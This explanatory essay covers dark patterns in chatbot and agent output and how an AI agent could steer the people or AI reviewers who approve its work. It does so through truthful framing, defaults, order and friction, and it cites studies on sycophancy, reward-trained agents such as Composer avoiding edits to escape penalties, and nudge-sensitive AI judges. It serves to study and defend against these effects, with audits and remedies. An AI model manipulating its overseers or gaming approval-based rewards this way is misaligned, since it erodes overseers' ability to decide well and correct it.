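The prompts were adversarial, so this doesn't mean that half of ordinary conversations contain dark patterns. In one prompt, a user describes a terrible day, says there is nobody else to talk to, and asks the chatbot to be a friend. A warm reply could count as user retention, though many people would call it kind. Harmful generation fits the idea of a dark pattern worst, but leaving it out would lower the average only to about 47 percent.

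The scoring is less certain for some categories than for others. Three people checked 1,680 replies and agreed with the judging models on 86 to 89 percent of labels. Agreement was nearly perfect for harmful generation (kappa of at least 0.90) but only moderate for sneaking (0.42 to 0.56), which is the most common category and one of the hardest to judge. Gemini, one of the three judging models, gave its own family of models better scores for brand bias than the other two judges did.

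Later work has expanded the list of patterns. *DarkPatterns-LLM* (2025) has 401 examples in seven categories of harm, with safe and unsafe replies to compare. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (2026) also considers the design of the chat interface, which tests of a model alone would miss. It lists 37 patterns, according to 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative Dark Patterns of AI Chatbots*.

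### What users notice

In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), 34 participants compared pairs of chatbot replies, one neutral and one containing a dark pattern, in eleven scenarios. Participants readily noticed replies that broke a strong social norm, such as by claiming professional authority, seemed to have a commercial motive, or asked for private information. They often missed flattery, politeness and long-windedness, or took them for ordinary help.

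Most participants resisted the patterns they recognised, but some accepted or preferred them because the replies were comforting, convenient or entertaining. Participants disagreed about whether to blame the company, the model or the user. The sample was small, so the study is better evidence of how people interpret these replies than of how often they notice them.

*AI Watchdog* reports a live experiment in which 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot scripted to use dark patterns. Participants could flag anything manipulative, but 80 percent never flagged a dark pattern. Participants flagged sycophancy 4 percent of the time and followed the advice that came with it 77 percent of the time. Those who received no warnings followed 71.7 percent of the recommendations the chatbot steered them toward. Every group talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment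 can't show how many people would have followed the same advice from a neutral one.

### Why models produce dark patterns

The usual explanation for dark patterns in generated web pages is that models learn from a web where these patterns are common, and may reproduce them as normal design. Models also learn from text about design, including advertising. Mathur and colleagues quote a supplier of shopping tools that promised to "create a sense of urgency to boost conversions". A model trained on enough advertising like this could easily associate a request for more sales with a countdown.

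Imitation would explain why deal banners and sign-up forms had so many dark patterns and search panels so few. But the evidence is indirect, since neither study compared models trained with and without such pages. Chen and colleagues also told every model to make its component closely resemble a real shopping site, so even the 52.5 percent rate without added instructions may be partly due to that request.

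*Learning to Detect UI Principle Violations via Reinforcement Learning* adds that training mostly rewards code that works, and that many coding models never see their pages rendered. A form with a barely visible "No thanks" link can pass every test. This helps explain why training doesn't remove dark patterns, but not where they come from. *What You See Is Not What AI Gets* (2026) warns that deceptive pages written by models could perpetuate the problem if they become training data for later models.

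The evidence is strongest for commercial wording as a cause, because Chen and colleagues changed only the added instructions and the rate of dark patterns rose by almost 16 points. Commercial wording can't be the whole explanation, since more than half of the components had a dark pattern without it. A model may also learn many designs from the web, including manipulative ones, which a request for sales then makes more likely.

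Training on approval is a better explanation for flattery. Developers often train models to produce replies that people rate highly, and people tend to like hearing that they are right. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which training models to be warmer made them more sycophantic and less reliable. OpenAI also had to withdraw a ChatGPT update that validated users' harmful or delusional statements. Both cases show that training can change how much a model flatters people, though neither isolates the effect of ratings. Training on approval could also contribute to dark patterns in web design. The people who commissioned the shoe shop's pages were mostly happy with them, so training a model on their ratings would have done little to discourage dark patterns. The shop's customers might have objected, but the ratings would not have included their views.

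Models from the same developer had similar rates of dark patterns in DarkBench. This suggests that training matters, but those models probably share data as well as training methods. Kran and colleagues also say that some models are "explicitly designed" to favour their makers' products. Their benchmark can't establish that, because it measures only what the models wrote.

None of these explanations requires anyone, including the model, to intend manipulation. ChatGPT's remark about psychological triggers is not necessarily an admission of intent, because marketing guides describe the same techniques in much the same words, and a model could have learned the description along with the design.

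## How an AI agent could steer the people who approve its work

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that uses software to carry out tasks such as editing files or placing orders. Many agents have to ask permission before they act. An agent's overseer is the person or AI system that approves, rejects or chooses among its proposals. Because the agent usually writes the request, it controls much of the choice architecture, including which options the overseer sees, which comes first and what happens if the overseer does nothing.

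A rule against lying could leave an agent free to use that control to win approval. The argument has three premises:

1. Training rewards the agent when overseers accept its proposals.
2. Training stops the agent from making false statements.
3. Presentation affects how often overseers accept a proposal.

If all three are true, training should favour whichever truthful presentations win the most approval, whether or not they help the overseer decide well.

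### A truthful request in two versions

Suppose an agent maintains the imaginary newspaper's website and has written a fix for a fault in the payment page. Priya, an engineer, can install the fix now or wait for a colleague to review it. In its request to her, the agent makes three true statements: the fix passed all 40 automated tests, installing it takes two minutes, and a review usually takes a day.

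In the plain version, "Install now" and "Hold for review" are equal buttons in random order, and neither is preselected. In the steered version, "Install now" comes first and is preselected, while "Hold for review" opens a second page that asks for a reason. The statements about the fix are the same in both.

A common model of yes-or-no decisions gives the chance of approval as

P(approve) = 1/(1 + exp(−x))

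where x adds up everything that pulls Priya towards approving or away from it. When x is zero, she is equally likely to approve or refuse. Suppose she has mild doubts, so that x is −0.5 in the plain version. Suppose also that preselecting "Install now" adds 0.6, putting it first adds 0.2, and the extra step to refuse adds 0.5. These weights are illustrative and don't come from an experiment.

| Presentation | x | Chance of approval |
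|---|---|---|
| Plain | −0.5 | 38% |
| "Install now" preselected | 0.1 | 52% |
| Preselected and first | 0.3 | 57% |
| Preselected and first, with an extra step to refuse | 0.8 | 69% |

Over 1,000 requests like this one, overseers would approve about 690 with the steered version and about 378 with the plain version. The steering would lead them to skip about 310 reviews even though they had learned nothing new about the fixes.

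In this model, steering works best on people who are close to undecided. If Priya had watched the fix break the payment page in a test, x might start at −4, and the same three changes would raise approval only from about 2 percent to 6 percent. This fits the human evidence that order and decoys have little effect on people with strong preferences. The model is less realistic in adding the weights together, since the effects of two design changes may overlap.

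An agent can learn to steer its overseers without anyone planning it and without intending to manipulate them. Early in training, an agent's requests vary more or less at random. It might write "I'll install this at 5 pm unless you object", which makes installation the default, or ask anyone who wants a review to explain why, which adds friction. If overseers accept these requests more often, the agent earns more reward, and training makes it more likely to write that way again. A/B tests can produce unintended dark patterns in much the same way.

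### Nearest unblocked strategy

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the general problem "nearest unblocked strategy". According to Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, if developers penalize the action that a system's goal ranks highest, the system may next choose the most similar action that escapes the penalty.

In Arbital's example, an AI with the goal of making people happy plans to give them heroin. Its developers penalise that, so it turns to cocaine. They penalise every prohibited drug, and it looks for a new one. They penalise giving people drugs at all, and it plans to pay humans to do it. Each penalty covers the behaviour the developers have seen, but as the AI becomes more capable, it finds options they did not foresee.

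The problem depends on three conditions, all of which an agent seeking approval could meet. First, the system must be searching for whatever scores well. Planning is one kind of search and training by reward is another, so an agent can meet this condition without reasoning about its overseer. Second, there must be too many similar options to list. Developers could ban the centre square in noughts and crosses and be sure that no other square has the same effect, but they couldn't list every way to word and arrange a request. Third, the developers must be unable to specify exactly what they want. A fair presentation is hard to specify, as the school cafeteria's director found when she looked for a neutral order for the food.

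Arbital compares this to people who obey the letter of a law after it bans a profitable practice. An example is designers who replace a blacklisted dark pattern with a similar one that isn't on the list.

Paul, a commenter on the article, accepts the logic but doubts that it matters much. He expects sensible developers to avoid systems that maximise a fixed goal minus a list of penalties, because such designs look hopeless for many other reasons. The article's author replies that advanced systems will probably search for the highest-scoring option in some form, even if developers build them around human approval.

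A ban on lying doesn't necessarily push an agent towards manipulation. Priya would also be more likely to approve a better fix or a clearer explanation. Training will favour these too if they raise approval, especially if the agent can find them more easily than a self-serving layout. Steering is most likely when the work is hard to improve and the approval request is easy to change.

### Does training reward approval?

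At least one widely used product has trained a model directly on whether people accept its suggestions. Cursor, a code editor, has a feature called Tab that predicts a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing one key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the method with a simplified reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and zero if the model suggests nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

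0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 percent. Cursor's real reward is more complicated, but the new model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. Part of the gain may have come from better timing, as well as from better suggestions.

That is probably good for programmers, who don't want constant interruptions. The example shows that the first premise can be true, but not that it is true of every agent. Developers also train coding agents in simulated environments, where the reward can depend on whether the code works rather than on a user's approval.

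The second premise is also only partly true. Models still make false statements, and an agent that can win approval by lying has less reason to find another way. Honesty rules differ in how much they cover, and a broader rule would leave the agent fewer ways to steer.

### How often people approve an agent's requests

Physicians and other experts respond to defaults and the order of options, so an overseer's expertise is unlikely to make the third premise false. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved 97 percent of the agent's requests to carry out an action but rejected 39 percent of the plans it presented.

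The form of the request might explain some of that gap, since a plan is presented for people to read and comment on, while a permission prompt is mainly a request to let the agent continue. But most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, and a plan contains more to disagree with, so the comparison can't show how often people would approve the same action in each form.

In a more informative experiment from the same article, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use the agent on a coding task, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. In the model of Priya's decision, that difference corresponds to a change in x of about 1.4, slightly more than the three design changes produce together.

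The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Those who saw more than 50 prompts may also have differed from the rest. Anthropic published the results to support replacing most of these prompts with an automatic check, which gave it a reason to emphasise human failures. Still, a drop from 17 to 5 percent fits what *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had earlier called "approval fatigue", where people who must approve many requests stop paying close attention.

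The number and timing of an agent's requests are also part of the choice architecture. If an agent splits its work into 60 small requests, reviewers will probably scrutinize the last one less than if it had made three large requests, even if it describes the work accurately either way.

### Trials in which chatbots steered people

Of several experiments on how far a chatbot can influence people's choices, an early one came closest to testing a ban on lying. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) told GPT-4, acting as a shopping assistant, to steer customers subtly towards one of two products without lying. They estimated that about 36 percent of participants would have chosen the other product if the assistant had steered them towards it. About 39 percent didn't notice the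 steering, but it also worked on those who did. The purchases were hypothetical, which may have made people easier to sway.

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people considered hypothetical scenarios, each with one good option and three that could harm them, before and after talking to a chatbot. Some talked to a neutral chatbot, some to one with a hidden aim, and some to one with a hidden aim and a list of psychological tactics. In emotional dilemmas, people moved to a harmful option in 12.8 percent of cases with the neutral chatbot and in 42.3 percent with the hidden aim alone. For financial choices, the corresponding figures are 28.3 and 61.4 percent in the results section but 35.8 and 62.3 percent in the abstract.

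The list of tactics made almost no difference to how often people moved to a harmful option, so a chatbot with a goal may not need to be taught how to persuade. But the trial doesn't isolate the effect of truthful steering, because the chatbots could lie. The one with the list of tactics used fabricated information in 3.9 percent of its replies about financial choices.

A larger trial separated the effect of the order of options from the effect of how a chatbot talks about them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people picked an e-book from a real catalogue, using either a search engine or a chatbot that ran on one of five models. The researchers secretly labelled a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time. Afterwards, they asked participants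 which books the system had promoted. The table's detection score is the share of a participant's answers that were correct, or zero if they noticed no bias.

| How participants found books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
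| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Placing sponsored books first had little effect. The chatbot's rate was above chance, but its difference from the search engine's rate was not statistically significant. The chatbot's descriptions had a far larger effect, which the labels did not significantly reduce.

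Salvi and colleagues also examined how the chatbots persuaded people. Fabrication was rare, and only about 3 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than in those of other books. The best predictors of success were warnings and reservations about the unsponsored books, followed by flat, brief descriptions of them. Both tactics are forms of asymmetric presentation that can be entirely true, and an agent could use them just as easily when it compares installing a fix with holding it for review. However, the chatbots chose their own tactics, so the study can't establish that these two caused the effect. The chatbots also embellished their descriptions of sponsored books much more often, and some of the embellishment may have been inaccurate.

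Participants did not seem to regret their choices much. Those the chatbot had persuaded were about as willing as the others to keep their book rather than trade it for a dollar. After learning of the sponsorship, about 5 percentage points fewer kept it. As with mild dark patterns, an overseer's satisfaction is weak evidence that nobody steered the decision.

An engineer who will be held responsible if a payment page breaks may be harder to steer than a shopper choosing a book, which is a matter of taste. The engineer also has a duty to check the work, while the shopper has no duty to check what a chatbot says. Still, Anthropic's testers give little reason to expect that engineers will resist better.

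### When the overseer is another AI system

Companies increasingly use one AI system to check another, partly because people can't keep up with the volume of requests. Choice architecture may still influence these AI reviewers, even though they don't get tired.

Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026), in *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges*, compared people and models in a game where players choose a basket of prizes. Each kind of prize is worth a known number of points, but the player has to pay to reveal how many of each a basket contains. A good player reveals enough to choose well and then stops. The researchers added defaults, suggestions and highlights, some of which pointed to worse choices. Dolan (2026), in *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans*, gives these figures from the study, which tested 14 models.

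| Cue | People who followed it | Models that followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Preselected basket | 88% | 99–100% for several models |
| Random suggestion at the start | 35% | Much higher for many models |
| Suggestion after the player has chosen | 25% | 7–13% for some models |
| Highlight on less useful information | 57% | 83–100% for most models |

Accepting the default was often sensible. In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025), an earlier version of the study, the default was the basket with the most prizes, and offering it raised people's average score from about 161 to 175 points. Most of the models that Cherep and colleagues tested scored slightly higher still. But most also accepted the default when another basket was better. Models that spent more computation on reasoning sometimes behaved more like people, though not consistently, and they cost much more to run.

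The same research group tested models in a more realistic setting, an online shop, in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025). Their tool, ABxLab, alters web pages before an AI agent sees them. They had 17 models choose between pairs of products in more than 80,000 trials, and had 30 people make 1,500 of the same choices.

Viewing a product first changed people's chance of choosing it by about 4 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant. For the models, the effect ranged from −35 points for Claude 3.5 Haiku to +89 points for GPT-4.1 Nano. When the products had the same rating and price, most models favoured the second one they viewed, so an agent couldn't rely on showing its preferred option first to sway an AI overseer. Order had no significant effect on GPT-5 or o3 in those matched trials, but a line that called one product a top pick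 or best seller, or gave a similar cue, raised their chance of choosing it by about 50 points on average.

When the researchers told models that the user distrusted expert recommendations, expert endorsements lost nearly all their influence. An AI overseer with clear criteria may therefore be harder to steer than one told only to pick the better option.

Studies of AI judges, which are models that compare or score other models' answers, find less position bias in some newer systems. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, showed 21 judges pairs of answers in both orders. Without position bias, the first answer should win half the time. Its win rate differed from 50 percent by 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. Two judges had a strong position bias even though each nearly always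 gave the same verdict when a pair was repeated in the same order. Repeating a question without changing the order would make such a judge look reliable.

A model that shows little order bias on one task may show more on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 4.1 points from 50 percent in the study by Norman and colleagues. But in *BayesJudge* (2026), which used different texts, 908 of the same model's verdicts depended on order, and it favoured the second answer in 794 of them and the first in only one. An average can also hide biases that cancel out. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) examined judges that score answers against written criteria and found that changing the order could change the top-ranked answer in 21 to 38 percent of cases, even for the judge with the least overall bias.

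*Magentic Marketplace*, a 2025 study of simulated markets, is a closer parallel to approving an agent's proposals. AI agents bought meals or building work for customers from other AI agents that represented businesses. The buyers accepted the first proposal they received 60 to 100 percent of the time, while a business's place in the search results had only a modest effect. Under those conditions, a seller's agent could gain more by answering quickly than by making a better offer.

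### Has any agent steered its overseer unprompted?

None of these studies shows an AI agent arranging options against its overseer on its own initiative or as a result of training for approval. In the trials with people, researchers told the chatbots to steer the participants, and in the tests of AI overseers, researchers mostly arranged the options themselves. DarkBench did not test whether agents present proposals in ways that win approval.

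The nearest real case is Composer, a coding agent that Cursor trains partly on users' responses. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made. Composer then learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that Composer was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

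Training on people's responses changed how Composer approached its users in a way its developers didn't want, apparently without any need for a false claim. Nobody had told it to avoid edits. The case supports the idea that selection can change the form of a proposal. It isn't an example of a dark pattern, though, because asking a question gives the user more control over the decision, while the steered version of Priya's request gives her less.

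There is also some evidence that AI systems can tailor a presentation to an AI audience. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025), a seller's AI agent made minor changes to product descriptions to suit AI buyers' preferences, which gained the seller substantial market share. However, those buyers were choosing products and had no authority over the agent that wrote the descriptions.

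### Objections to the argument

The most practical objection is that overseers need someone to structure their choices. Priya doesn't want a list of every way to repair the payment page, and a recommended option may save her from a mistake. In the trial by Sabour and colleagues, people who talked to the neutral chatbot about emotional dilemmas switched to the best option in 28.2 percent of cases, more than twice as often as they switched to a harmful one. The benefit was less clear for financial choices, where 31.7 percent switched to the best option and 28.3 percent to a harmful one. A default or a shortlist is therefore not evidence of manipulation, and an agent that never recommended anything could leave its overseer worse off.

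Overseers can also set the format themselves. The newspaper could require two equal buttons in random order, which would remove all three levers from the example. The agent would still decide which fixes to propose, when to ask, and how much to write about the risks of waiting versus installing. The study of e-book choices suggests that this last decision may matter more than the order of the options.

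Another reply is that developers can reward results as well as approval. Composer's developers, for instance, tracked whether its edits stayed in the code and whether users sent dissatisfied messages. This helps, but a simple calculation shows its limits. Suppose the agent gains one point for each fix it installs, loses five if the fix later breaks something, and scores zero if Priya holds it for review. If a fraction q of the fixes break something, the agent's expected score for each request is

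P(approve) × (1 − 5q)

When 30 percent of fixes cause problems, the second term is negative, so the agent scores lower by winning more approvals. When 10 percent do, the steered version raises the expected score from 0.19 to 0.34. The penalty discourages steering only for fixes with more than a 20 percent chance of causing problems. Priya might well want to review a fix with a 10 percent chance of breaking the payment page, but the agent would still score higher by talking her out of it.

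A larger penalty would lower that threshold, and so would giving the agent points when Priya has good reason to hold a proposal for review. Either change requires developers to decide how much her review is worth, which they can't work out from approval rates. They also need to find out when a fix has caused harm, but a fault that appears months later may never affect the agent's reward.

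## Ways to test and constrain how options are presented

If developers can't rely on rewards to keep an agent's requests fair, overseers can set rules for the requests themselves. They can ask for symmetry, so that saying yes and saying no take the same effort, or for randomisation, so that no option always gets the best position. A rule to "present the options neutrally" won't work, because no layout is neutral. Where there is a good reason for an uneven layout, overseers can ask the agent's developer to state it.

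### Six remedies and their costs

Most of the evidence for the remedies below comes from ballots, shops, hospitals and consent banners, not from trials with people who approve an AI agent's work. The example used here is the purchasing manager whose agent proposes three suppliers.

The approval software could shuffle the suppliers after the agent has submitted them. Shuffling spreads the advantage of coming first among the suppliers but doesn't remove it. It also discards whatever the agent knew about which supplier was best, and Ursu's simulations suggest that a good ranking can help the person choosing a lot. A compromise is to shuffle only the suppliers that the agent rates about equally, or to sort them by something the manager picked, such as price. An AI overseer can judge the list afresh in both orders, which a person can't do after reading it once, and pass the case to a person if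 its answers differ. This doubles the computation.

An equal-steps rule would let the manager approve or refuse with one click, much as California requires for privacy choices. If the software asks for a reason when she refuses, it should also ask for one when she approves. Equal steps are the wrong rule when one mistake is far worse than the other. Deleting a customer database, for example, should take longer than leaving it alone. In such cases, the option that people can't reverse should have the extra step, and the overseer should decide where that step goes.

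Removing preselection forces a decision. Josephs, Bayard and colleagues (2018), in *Active Choice Intervention Increases Advance Directive Completion*, randomly assigned 1,279 new employees to an active choice or to the usual procedure. The active choice led more of them to complete an advance directive, a document that sets out the medical care a person wants if they become too ill to say. This is evidence that people will act when asked, but it doesn't show that they choose better. Each required choice also takes attention, which runs short when an agent sends 50 requests a day. There must also be a fallback for when a manager is on holiday and can't answer. Waiting is usually the safer fallback, but not if a factory is about to run out of parts.

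A permanent "none of these" button lets a manager choosing among three suppliers reject them all without having to think of a fourth. Without it, she may approve the least bad of three poor proposals because the screen has no other option. However, some people will press the button to avoid a hard decision, and it doesn't show what is missing from the options.

A list of rejected options shows the manager what the agent left out. The agent could add a line such as "Supplier D: 8 percent cheaper, dropped because delivery takes three weeks", and if her warehouse is full, she might reply that three weeks is fine. The fault-tree experiments suggest that such a list would help more than a general warning that other suppliers exist. But the agent still writes the list, so it could include absurd suppliers to make its shortlist look good, or give a reason that played no part in its choice. It may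 also never have looked at the best supplier.

Catching that last failure requires a second source, either a person or another AI system, to draw up its own options without seeing the agent's. This is the most expensive remedy because it repeats much of the work, and it helps only if the second source doesn't rely on the same supplier directory. A company could save money by using a second source only for large orders and a random sample of small ones.

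All of this is easier if the agent only fills in fixed fields for the proposal, price, risks and alternatives, and leaves the layout to software that the overseer controls.

### An audit of order

Suppose the manager's company reviews 400 decisions in which the agent offered two suppliers and privately recorded which one it preferred. The software randomized the order for each decision, and the preferred supplier came first 200 times and second 200 times. Reviewers accepted it 62 percent of the time when it was first and 50 percent when it was second.

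The gap is 12 percentage points. Its standard error, a measure of how much the gap would vary by luck if the company repeated the audit, is

√(0.62 × 0.38/200 + 0.50 × 0.50/200) ≈ 0.049

or about 5 points. The 95 percent interval extends about two standard errors either way, from roughly 2 to 22 points.

Chance therefore probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Neither does quality, because the same kinds of proposal appeared in both places. If the estimate of 12 points is right, the order settled at least 12 of every 100 decisions, and the agent would win 62 percent of the time by always putting its favourite first, compared with 56 percent under random order. But the interval is wide, running from 2 points, which might be too small to act on, to 22, which would mean that the reviews were failing badly. Halving it would take 1,600 decisions, or about three years for a team that makes ten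 a week. The true uncertainty could also be larger than the formula gives if a handful of reviewers made most of the decisions.

The audit measures only the reviewers' behavior. Because the software set the order, the result would be the same for an agent that had never tried to steer anyone. To learn whether the agent tries to steer reviewers, the company has to look at the order the agent submitted before the shuffle. An agent that nearly always lists its preferred supplier first may be ranking honestly, so the company would also need to know whether the suppliers it preferred turned out to be better.

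The audit also can't detect anything that was the same in both orders. The comparison wouldn't reveal whether the agent left out the best supplier, described one supplier warmly in four sentences and the other flatly in one, or sent every request at 6 pm on a Friday. The company could test for omissions by having a second source add options to 40 randomly chosen decisions. If reviewers picked an added option in 8 of them, the rate would be 20 percent, with an interval of roughly 10 to 35 percent. This would show that the shortlists were leaving out options reviewers preferred, but not that the agent had hidden them, since it may not have found them.

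Other presentation choices are riskier to test. Randomly adding a step to refusal would deliberately weaken oversight in half the cases, so a company should test this only on practice decisions. It can also plant proposals with known faults among those decisions, as Anthropic did with its dangerous command, and measure how often reviewers catch them under each layout. This measurement is needed because reviewers who approve everything would also show an order gap of zero.

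### Does telling people help?

Leaving the layout alone and telling overseers about it would be much easier. The publicity test counts it in a design's favour if the design still works after it has been explained, but for an overseer that result is a problem, because the explanation did not remove the influence.

In *Warning*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) asked Carnegie Mellon alumni and *New York Times* readers to fill in a hypothetical advance directive. For treatments such as dialysis or a feeding tube, the form had either comfort or longer life preselected. Some people learned about the defaults before they filled in the form, and others afterwards. Everybody then filled it in again with nothing preselected. The table gives averages across five treatments.

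| Situation | Chose comfort, comfort preselected at first | Chose comfort, longer life preselected at first | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First form, no warning | 46.9% | 30.2% | 16.7 |
| First form, after a warning | 50.7% | 41.2% | 9.5 |
| Second form without defaults, for people who had no earlier warning | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11.0 |

The warning also said that other people were getting the opposite default, so participants had little reason to take theirs as advice. More than half the gap still remained. With a warning, the effect was statistically significant on average across the five treatments, but for only one of them taken separately.

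The last row matters most for people who approve an agent's proposals. Participants knew about the default and had to answer again on a form with nothing preselected, yet their answers still leaned towards the original default. A reviewer who has seen the agent's choice may likewise lean towards it, even if the next screen is neutral. It would be better to ask for the reviewer's own view before showing the agent's choice.

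More than three quarters of people chose comfort as their overall goal for care whatever the default, with or without a warning. These were educated volunteers making hypothetical choices, and Loewenstein and colleagues suspect that less educated people would have less settled views.

In *Can nudges be transparent and yet effective?*, Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues (2018) tested a default contribution towards cutting carbon emissions in a laboratory experiment. They told some participants that the default might influence them, told others its purpose, and told a third group both. None of these messages significantly changed the default's effect. In a 2016 working paper on the experiment, they had called the result for the message about possible influence somewhat inconclusive.

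*Transparency and nudging*, a review by Michaelsen (2024), reports that most other experiments also found that disclosing a nudge did not weaken its effect. Among studies of defaults with real stakes, only one found that disclosure weakened the effect. In that study, the share of people who gave part of a 50-cent bonus to charity fell from 62 to 50 percent with disclosure. Disclosure made no difference in a shop experiment that listed products in order of carbon footprint.

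Michaelsen doubts that these experiments prove as much as they seem to. In several, about half the participants or fewer could say what the disclosure had told them. In two others, about a third noticed a preselected option without help, and fewer than 60 percent did even when a message pointed it out. A warning can't protect people who don't take it in, so the experiments test the usual kind of notice more than they test real understanding. A disclosure can also influence people by itself, and in one experiment it changed behaviour slightly more than the default did. An agent that writes its own disclosures would therefore have another means of influence to optimise.

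### Warnings during a conversation

Warnings may work better if they appear as the steering happens. In the *AI Watchdog* experiment, a separate program read each reply from a scripted chatbot, and a cartoon dog barked when the program detected a dark pattern. The researchers split the participants into five groups of 30.

| Help that participants got | Followed the steered recommendations |
|---|---|
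| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing on dark patterns beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing plus a writing exercise | 59.3% |
| Warning that they could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warning that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the dismissible warning differed significantly from no help, but the two kinds of warning didn't differ significantly from each other. The researchers had expected the written reply to work best, because making people stop and think has reduced overreliance on AI in some one-off decisions. They suggest that writing a reply may have used up attention people needed for the conversation, but they didn't measure attention. Anyone who plans to make reviewers type a justification for every approval should test whether it helps.

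One decision in the experiment came close to pure choice architecture. The chatbot described one Paris hotel in two or three warm sentences and its rival in a single plain one, although the rival was cheaper and had better ratings. Half of the people without help chose the worse hotel, compared with 13 percent of those who got the dismissible warning. These groups included only about 15 and 4 people who chose it, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the result is encouraging for a kind of steering that randomizing the order of options can't prevent.

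No kind of help improved the main planned measure, which was how often people flagged manipulation. In the group with dismissible warnings, about a third of the warning program's alerts came at points where the script had no dark pattern. Some of the benefit could therefore be general suspicion, which would also make people turn down good advice. The researchers acknowledge that the warning program itself steers people, and they want independent audits of it as well as of the chatbot.

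### What the developers' own rules cover

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a long document on how their models should behave, and both go further than banning false statements.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) bars Anthropic's models from deliberately creating false impressions, including through technically true statements or selective framing. It also bars influence that exploits psychological weaknesses or bypasses a person's reasoning, and treats reluctance to disclose an influence as a warning sign.

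These rules would catch much of the steering in Priya's approval request. Preselecting "Install now" misleads her if she reads it as advice and the agent chose it only to win approval. The extra page in front of "Hold for review" is harder to classify because it gives no false impression, and relying on people's dislike of extra steps may or may not count as exploiting a weakness. A list order that happens to favour the agent is even harder to classify.

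OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the 29 October 2026 revision of its Model Spec, which reorganised the document around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. That value alone would leave most choice architecture unconstrained. Another value, human agency, fits the problem better because it means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Hiding the "Hold for review" option weakens that ability even if every statement in the request is true.

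*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that is closer to the argument about training. In it, OpenAI criticises a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and says that a model shouldn't treat its prediction of what a user will eventually decide as a decision already made. A preselected box can treat a prediction this way. The new text also requires models to support oversight and make their actions legible, which should count against a request that makes the risks hard to find.

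The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* told models not to steer users towards the models' own agenda, for example through selective emphasis or omission. OpenAI also promised, as one of its "red lines", not to let anyone use its models for large-scale or targeted manipulation. Mowshowitz reports that the red lines are unchanged in the new Spec, and finds it similar to the old one in practice. The red lines seem to be about abuses such as political manipulation, so a lopsided list of suppliers probably doesn't cross one.

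### Checking whether models follow the rules

Neither company claims that its models always comply. OpenAI concedes that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). Anthropic promises on the web page for *Claude’s Constitution* to report departures from the document in places such as its system cards, which are published reports about its models. It also says that some of its specialised models don't fully fit the document. Chan argues in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that developers should describe how they make models follow their published rules and report how well they succeed.

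Outsiders can run such checks too. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six developers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84 percent on an earlier version of Anthropic's constitution. GPT-4.1 averaged 79 percent, with lower scores on some rules, including one against political manipulation. Those models are now out of date, but the method still works for rules that a single reply can break.

A single reply often can't show whether an agent is steering the user through presentation. Putting "Install now" at the top of one request is unremarkable, but a long run of requests can show whether the top place always goes to the option that benefits the agent. A tester could check this directly by having the agent present the same two software fixes twice, giving it credit in one run if the user installs fix A and in the other if the user installs fix B. The fixes are the same in both runs, so the layout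 should be too. If the top place, the preselected box and the warmer description keep going to whichever fix earns the agent credit, the agent is arranging the choice for its own benefit. The tester can conclude this without deciding what a neutral layout would look like. A model that recognises the test might behave better than usual, so the tester should build the paired runs from ordinary work.
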